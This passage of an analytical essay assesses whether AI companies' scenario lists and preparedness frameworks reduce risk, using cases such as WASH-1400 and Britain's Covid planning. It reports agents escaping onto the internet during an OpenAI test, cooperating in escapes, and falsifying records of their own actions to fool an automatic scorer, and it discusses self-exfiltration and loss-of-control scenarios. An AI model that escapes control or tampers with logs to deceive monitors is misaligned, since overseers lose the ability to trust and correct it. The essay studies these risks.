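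The run then continued for about two and a half hours, far over the 30-minute limit in OpenAI's August rules. It should have stopped automatically, and when it didn't, staff were unsure whether they were supposed to stop it. Still, the response was clearly better than in the summer, when agents had been on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. It also shows how writing down an assumption helps. OpenAI could say at once which part of its argument had failed, and it paused training and testing of its most capable models while it checked the repair.

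The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of OpenAI's November safety post. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This deals with the slowest part of the September response, but it still depends on someone giving the order.

### The unfinished framework

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the new measures to reporters as part of a wider tightening as models improve, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI judged Astra under the existing framework in September, and no new version appears to have come out by early December.

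The delay leaves the 2025 text in force even though OpenAI has said that it needs a broader approach. The incidents suggest that a new version should set safeguards for research models according to what they can reach during a test, whether or not anyone plans to release them, and should explain how OpenAI will assess large groups of agents. It would also help to specify more exactly how much proof of safety is enough. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that the 2025 version left this very unclear for its safeguards against misalignment.

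### Failures that leave no report

The public record is a biased test of the lists because it includes only failures that happened and that somebody noticed. Suppose a company's models attempt 100 harmful actions on its list in one year and 10 that nobody had thought of. If safeguards stop 95 of the first group and 5 of the second, the public sees ten incidents, half of them from outside the list. The list looks poor, even though the safeguards stopped 95% of the attempts it covered and only 50% of the others.

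Undetected failures bias the record the other way. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The cases were small, and the agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer, not people. Ajeya Cotra, one of the reviewers, had expected to find a few separate escapes and was surprised by the scale, the cooperation and the tampering. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she warns that later groups of agents could conceal their actions better, so the next serious incident may be harder to detect.

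The incidents are also mostly of one kind, because hacking tests run on computers that keep detailed logs. They provide almost no evidence on whether the companies' biological or fraud scenarios are good. For the scenarios the incidents are relevant to, companies could greatly improve the evidence by publishing how many attempts their safeguards stopped and how many of those were of a type already on the list. OpenAI's new monitoring should give it most of the data it needs for this.

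## Whether mapping scenarios lowers risk

A list of downside scenarios prevents nothing by itself. It lowers risk only if it leads somebody to take an effective action that they would not otherwise have taken. The size of the reduction is roughly a product of four factors:

reduction in risk = coverage × chance of action × effect of the action × share due to the map

Coverage, as before, is the listed scenarios' share of the total risk. The chance of action is the probability that the company acts on a listed scenario, and the effect is the share of that scenario's risk that the action removes. The last factor allows for what would have happened anyway. If a company checks its customers' identities because its banks insist on it, the checks may stop scammers, but little of that benefit comes from the company's fraud scenario.

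The table starts from invented values and then changes one factor at a time.

| Case | Coverage | Chance of action | Effect | Share due to the map | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 8.4% |
| The list is complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 12% |
| The company always acts | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 16.8% |
| Nobody would have acted without the map | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 21% |

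With these values, completing the list helps much less than acting on every scenario already on it. Completing the list would be the more helpful of the two if coverage were very low, say 0.1, because it would then multiply the reduction by ten.

Mapping can also increase risk, because managers who see that staff have dealt with every listed scenario may become less careful about everything else. If this false assurance raised the remaining risk by 10%, total risk would go from 91.6% of its original level to 100.8%, slightly higher than with no map.

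Nobody has measured these factors at an AI company, so most of the evidence has to come from other fields.

### What a map can change

The most obvious benefit of mapping scenarios is that it gains time. Two weeks before China disclosed the pneumonia cases in Wuhan, South Korean health officials held a tabletop exercise about pneumonia caused by an unknown pathogen from China. The Japan Times (2022) calls the timing a fluke, but not the choice of subject. South Korea had overhauled its defences after a 2015 outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is also caused by a coronavirus.

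During the exercise, experts developed testing techniques and a procedure for identifying the pathogen. RNZ (2020), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reports that they used both when the first suspected patient appeared on January 20. Lee Sang-won, one of the experts who led the drill, called the match "blind luck" but said the exercise had saved them a lot of time.

This is about as good as the evidence for scenario work gets, because the scenario led to a specific preparation that was ready when people needed it. But the laboratories and staff were there because of MERS, and the country would presumably have developed a test later without the exercise, so the exercise deserves credit for the time saved. Saving time can still matter a lot. If cases double every three days, acting a week earlier means acting when there are about a fifth as many.

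AI companies hope for the same benefit when they start early on safeguards that take a long time to build. Their task is harder, because a safeguard designed around one model's failures may not suit the next model, whereas methods for detecting one coronavirus are a good start on detecting another.

Mapping scenarios can also improve the tests. For example, knowing that a biological scenario involves a beginner at a laboratory bench makes it clear that written questions are a poor substitute for practical work. But better tests reduce risk only if somebody acts on the results.

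Commitments made in advance are meant to raise that chance. A company that has already decided when it will stop doesn't have to settle the question as a launch date approaches. The Federation of American Scientists described the promises in the first frameworks as "costly signals" that the developers were serious. One was Anthropic's promise to pause if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. The Federation also warned that such promises depend on the developers' good faith, and that a phrase like "substantially increase the risk" leaves them wide latitude in interpreting it.

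Companies can also withdraw a promise before it constrains them. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, point out that Anthropic kept its commitment to pause but removed a commitment to plan its finances for one. A pause will be harder for a company to carry out if it hasn't budgeted for one. Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether anyone is still responsible for acting on a list, as the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team showed.

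Published scenarios at least give critics specific claims to dispute. METR could question Anthropic's risk report pathway by pathway, and Collman and colleagues quote the companies' frameworks line by line. Neither could have been nearly as specific if the companies had published only general assurances.

Scenarios can also spread dangerous ideas, and so can the search for them. OpenAI's 2023 challenge, for example, rewarded members of the public for devising catastrophic scenarios. Companies can avoid most of the danger by withholding the steps of the riskiest scenarios, but this also leaves critics with less detail to assess.

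### A reactor study that was right and ignored

In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both regulated and promoted nuclear power, and its officials wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by Thomas Wellock of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the regulatory work, describes their three-year, $3 million project to prove this by using fault trees to calculate the odds of a meltdown.

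The resulting report, WASH-1400, came out in 1975 and identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. But the data were limited, and the executive summary stated very low accident probabilities with far more confidence than the calculations justified. Critics attacked the report so strongly that in 1977 the NRC appointed a committee to review it. The committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the summary's "soothing tones". The NRC then disavowed the summary and told its staff to be cautious with such methods. One official remembered this as having "a chilling effect".

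Two months later, in March 1979, a small loss of coolant and errors by operators destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

The study had covered this accident well but did little to prevent it, because the chance that anyone would act on the findings was low. Its false assurance also discredited the whole report, including the parts that were right, though it may not have made operators careless. The 10% in the earlier example doesn't include this kind of damage. An AI company that oversells its scenario work risks discrediting the sound parts too.

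The study became useful after the accident. Official commissions called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing, reactor design and deciding what to inspect. Wellock thinks it helped that analysts no longer had to prove reactors safe and could concentrate on making them safer. AI companies are still trying to prove their models safe, since the company that assesses a model also wants to sell it.

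The match with Three Mile Island is weaker evidence for the study's probabilities. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found the accident consistent with the study's estimate for a release of that kind. The accident happened after about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States. But at the 95% confidence level, one accident in that time is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 70 reactor-years to one in 16,000, so very different estimates would also have been consistent with it.

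An online essay, *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, argues that the case has little relevance to AI because many people were already worried about reactors, the subject was highly specialised, and the study made a huge number of small predictions instead of a few important ones. The last reason is the strongest, since a long enough list will usually contain something that resembles the next accident. Reactor engineers could also study pumps and valves one at a time, whereas nobody can divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates. The reactor study therefore provides little evidence about how accurate AI companies' scenarios are. It is better evidence that organisations can pay for a good list of dangers and then fail to use it.

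### The wrong pandemic

Britain's government, by contrast, did prepare for the main scenario on its list, but Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". In 2019, people in Britain and abroad had widely believed that it was one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic.

The government's risk assessments contained two "reasonable worst-case scenarios" for infectious disease: an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of some other new disease. The table compares the 2019 versions with the official British figures for Covid-19.

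| | Deaths | People ill |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario: influenza pandemic | 820,000 | 32.8 million |
| Scenario: another new disease | 200 | 2,000 |
| Covid-19, to 2023 | More than 225,000 | About 22 million |

Covid-19 killed over a thousand times as many people as the scenario for a new disease had allowed for. The list's influenza scenario had far more deaths than Covid-19 caused, but comparing death tolls alone misses a gap in the planning. Officials who planned for influenza had assumed that widespread illness was inevitable and prepared to deal with its effects, giving little thought to stopping the spread, for example with a testing and tracing system that could grow quickly. According to Hallett, the government "virtually abandoned" its pandemic strategy the first time it faced a real pandemic.

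A scenario covers a danger only if preparing for the scenario would also help against the danger. For example, an AI company with a scenario about criminals attacking a power grid has listed cyberattacks, but preparing for that scenario may not help at all if the company's own models attack another company during a test.

The error arose because officials based the scenario for a new disease entirely on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, another coronavirus disease, which had spread relatively little. The government's expert committee had said that a new outbreak was likely, but that it could not yet estimate anything more about the likelihood or impact. Officials still put a death toll of 200 in the scenario, and the government took this to mean that only influenza could cause a pandemic.

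Katharine Hammond, who ran the government unit responsible for emergency planning, told the inquiry that preparing for several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than she had. This objection is reasonable, and AI companies could make it too. It is also easy to identify a missing scenario in hindsight. Hallett accepts that influenza was the biggest predictable threat, but she rejects the claim that nobody could have foreseen a larger coronavirus outbreak, because SARS and MERS had already shown that new coronaviruses could be dangerous. She recommends that governments plan for a range of scenarios for each risk and give less weight to how likely each one seems.

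The inquiry also found several cases of false assurance. Between 2008 and 2019, British risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for it and received only two interim plans, which public health agencies had written for their own use. Hallett is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed. The Welsh government's risk scores implied that it had become better at handling a pandemic, but its most senior civil servant later admitted that the way it described its risks "probably gave some inappropriate assurance".

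Northern Ireland's health department correctly warned in its 2018–19 risk register that the health service might be unable to cope with an emergency because of inadequate planning. The department didn't do enough about it, and told the inquiry that it had lacked the resources.

None of this shows that Britain would have done better without scenarios, since it might then have prepared for no pandemic at all. The inquiry also cannot establish how many lives a better list would have saved. South Korea's success does not settle the question, because the two countries differed in many other ways. South Korea had also planned for a repeat of an outbreak it remembered, and it was fortunate that the next pandemic was so similar.

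The British case supports the worry that a list draws attention away from whatever it omits, as the experiments with shortened fault trees also suggest. AI companies are probably more exposed to this problem because they have no past catastrophes to learn from, whereas British planners had more than a century of epidemics and still left out a large outbreak from a family of viruses they knew. However, a company can restrict a model it controls within hours, which is faster than any government can build a national testing system.

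### Lists kept for show

*Mission Improbable* (1999), by the sociologist Lee Clarke, examines plans for disasters that nobody really knew how to handle, including huge oil spills, an accident at the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, and nuclear war. Clarke called them "fantasy documents". Because the planners had almost no relevant experience, they borrowed from events that looked similar. Civil-defence planners, for example, treated evacuating cities before a nuclear war much like evacuating them before a natural disaster. The plans were most useful as symbols that helped persuade the public and regulators that experts had the danger under control.

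Clarke's book is a set of case studies, so it shows that such plans exist but not how common they are. It also mostly covers plans that people could hardly test in advance. AI companies can test many of their safeguards every day, and the refusal rates OpenAI publishes for dangerous requests are more than symbolic. The comparison with Clarke's plans fits better where nobody can run a test, as with a model that has already escaped human control. One way to tell whether a scenario is only for show is to check whether it has ever changed a decision.

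Collman and colleagues think AI companies' frameworks give a false impression of control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its warnings about superhuman AI, published their critique in 2025, but the views are their own and not MIRI's. They compare developing frontier AI to walking into a minefield, where you have to avoid the mines you can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones you can't yet detect. Most of the five frameworks they reviewed attempted the first task and some had started on the second, but the third was largely absent.

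Part of their argument is about threats missing from the list. Anthropic had promised to make the case that no threat model it wasn't evaluating carried a substantial risk, but the unlisted pathways could together carry one even if each looked negligible. They also point out that a model's abilities tend to improve together, so a model that crosses a listed threshold may have crossed another that nobody thought of, and safeguards against the first danger may do nothing about the second.

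Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the total risk, including from pathways they haven't anticipated, and to stop if it is too high. They accept that part of the estimate would be a guess, but argue that even a guess within a factor of ten would be useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different decisions from a 0.2% chance.

The request is fair, but companies could answer it with misleading numbers. The low numbers published in WASH-1400 made its summary more misleading. A company that wanted to keep building could likewise publish 0.2% for its unknown risks, and outsiders would have little to check it against. Collman and colleagues partly anticipate this by asking companies to explain how they reached each number, either in public or to auditors and regulators with the power to stop dangerous work.

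Collman and colleagues reviewed documents from December 2023 to March 2025, and some of their criticism is now out of date. Meta, for instance, now admits that its list is incomplete and tries to protect the general means of controlling a model, which is an attempt at the third task. The reviewers' objection that the frameworks paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a model's release looks stronger now, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test.

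Their most serious charge is that the frameworks provide cover for continued development. They expect that an honest estimate of total risk would frighten investors and prompt politicians to act, which gives companies a strong incentive not to make one. This is plausible, although they concede they can only guess how much of the problem is motivated reasoning and how much is honest error.

This would mean that mapping raises risk only if development would be slower without the frameworks, and there is no good evidence either way. The Federation worried in 2024 that the frameworks would make governments feel less need to act. Since then the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted rules for frontier developers, and the three states require companies to publish frameworks. The frameworks didn't prevent regulation, but they may have made it milder, because a legislature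 can more easily require what companies already do than write its own limits.

### When prevention fails

Most company scenarios end at the point where a safeguard is supposed to work. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha argues that companies have concentrated on tests, thresholds and limits on use, and have neglected what they and everyone else would do if those measures failed. Company frameworks have no explicit triggers or response plans for cases such as a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems, or a model that copies itself out of a company without becoming more capable.

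Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses to fix this. An official body would maintain a set of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them. The plan would specify what would make the organisation act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The registry's staff would compare the plans and look for gaps. An organisation might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if it didn't act as promised.

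Comparing plans is the most useful part because it lets organizations find conflicts before an emergency. For example, an AI company might rely on a cloud provider to shut off a stolen model, while the provider plans to wait for a court order.

Mengesha also cites experiments with climate change games, in which players together had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know exactly where the danger point was. This helps explain why companies might do too little about a vaguely defined threat. It is less clear that a registry would help, because it would show companies how the others planned to respond but wouldn't make the danger point any less uncertain.

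Mengesha acknowledges that the registry could fail. Its scenarios might be too narrow, organisations might mistake filed plans for real preparation, and some might make promises they have neither the means nor the intention to keep. Regular exercises would expose some of these problems, but OpenAI dropped its commitment to yearly safety drills in 2025.

Governments can use scenarios to find gaps in their own response. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, wrote three for the US government: a model that escapes control after taking over AI research, a foreign actor that steals a model's weights, and users who get around a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. For each, they asked how officials would find out and what those officials could do.

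In the first scenario, some of the company's employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, regular interviews with employees, and government auditors inside the companies. A general warning about loss of control would probably not have led anyone to think of a hotline. The paper is evidence that scenarios produce recommendations, but not that the government would adopt them or that they would work.

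Many response plans have a large advantage over safeguards designed for particular scenarios because they can also work for scenarios missing from the list. A fast way to shut down a model and warn other companies is useful whatever the model has done. In the first example, the map left 91.6% of the risk. If a general response plan then reduced the harm from every scenario by 10%, listed or not, it would remove another 9.2% of the original risk, slightly more than the 8.4% the map removed.

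A plan is useless if staff don't recognise the emergency, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after early warnings of the Hugging Face attack. Some catastrophes might also leave no time to respond. Mengesha accepts that prevention is still the best investment against human extinction, and argues only that the next dollar or hour may do more good if spent on preparing for failure.

### Experiments and expert opinion

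Psychologists have run controlled experiments on the premortem, a simple technique related to scenario mapping in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down the reasons. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people, divided into five groups, to evaluate a plan for a swine flu epidemic at a university. One group carried out a premortem, three looked for problems in more ordinary ways, such as listing pros and cons, and one served as a control. Confidence in the plan fell most in the premortem group.

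This is encouraging, because false assurance can cancel out the whole benefit of a map, and a premortem seems to reduce it with little effort. But the researchers measured confidence, not outcomes. Nobody carried out the plan, so the researchers could not tell whether the premortem had made people more accurate or just more pessimistic. A method that made people doubt a good plan would have produced the same result. It is also uncertain whether the effect would last in a company where people have worked on a model for a year and want to release it.

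Supporters of premortems often cite the claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Klein gave this figure in a 2007 article and attributed it to a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. That study found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain, but it didn't establish that the reasons were correct. A longer list of failures is useful to a preparedness team only if some of the additions are real dangers that the team then acts on.

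Experts, at least, believe that assessing risks in advance works. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 of them about 27 safety measures. The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction and other threats to public health, and harmful bias. The table shows the range of agreement across the four risks for three of the most popular measures.

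| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |

These figures show how many experts expected some benefit, not how large a benefit they expected, so a measure that 86% of experts think works could still reduce the risk by only 1%. The experts also tended to support measures in general. For disruption of critical sectors, more than half of them supported most of the 27 measures, so the survey doesn't separate the best ideas from the merely reasonable ones very well. The risk assessments also included tests of dangerous abilities, so the experts weren't judging scenarios alone.

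A bigger problem is that Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried the measures out properly and that a capable regulator oversaw them. This was sensible for comparing the measures on their merits, but it removes most of the doubt about whether anyone would act, which is where the reactor study and Northern Ireland's risk register failed. Several experts raised the issue anyway in their written comments, warning that a company's own staff might be biased towards release and that no assessment could predict every risk.

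The sample may also lean towards people who favour such measures. Uuk and colleagues chose 303 experts to invite, and only a quarter replied. Academics and non-profit staff were more willing to take part than people in industry. Only about six of the 76 respondents worked in industry, where people are most likely to know how often a risk assessment changes a decision.
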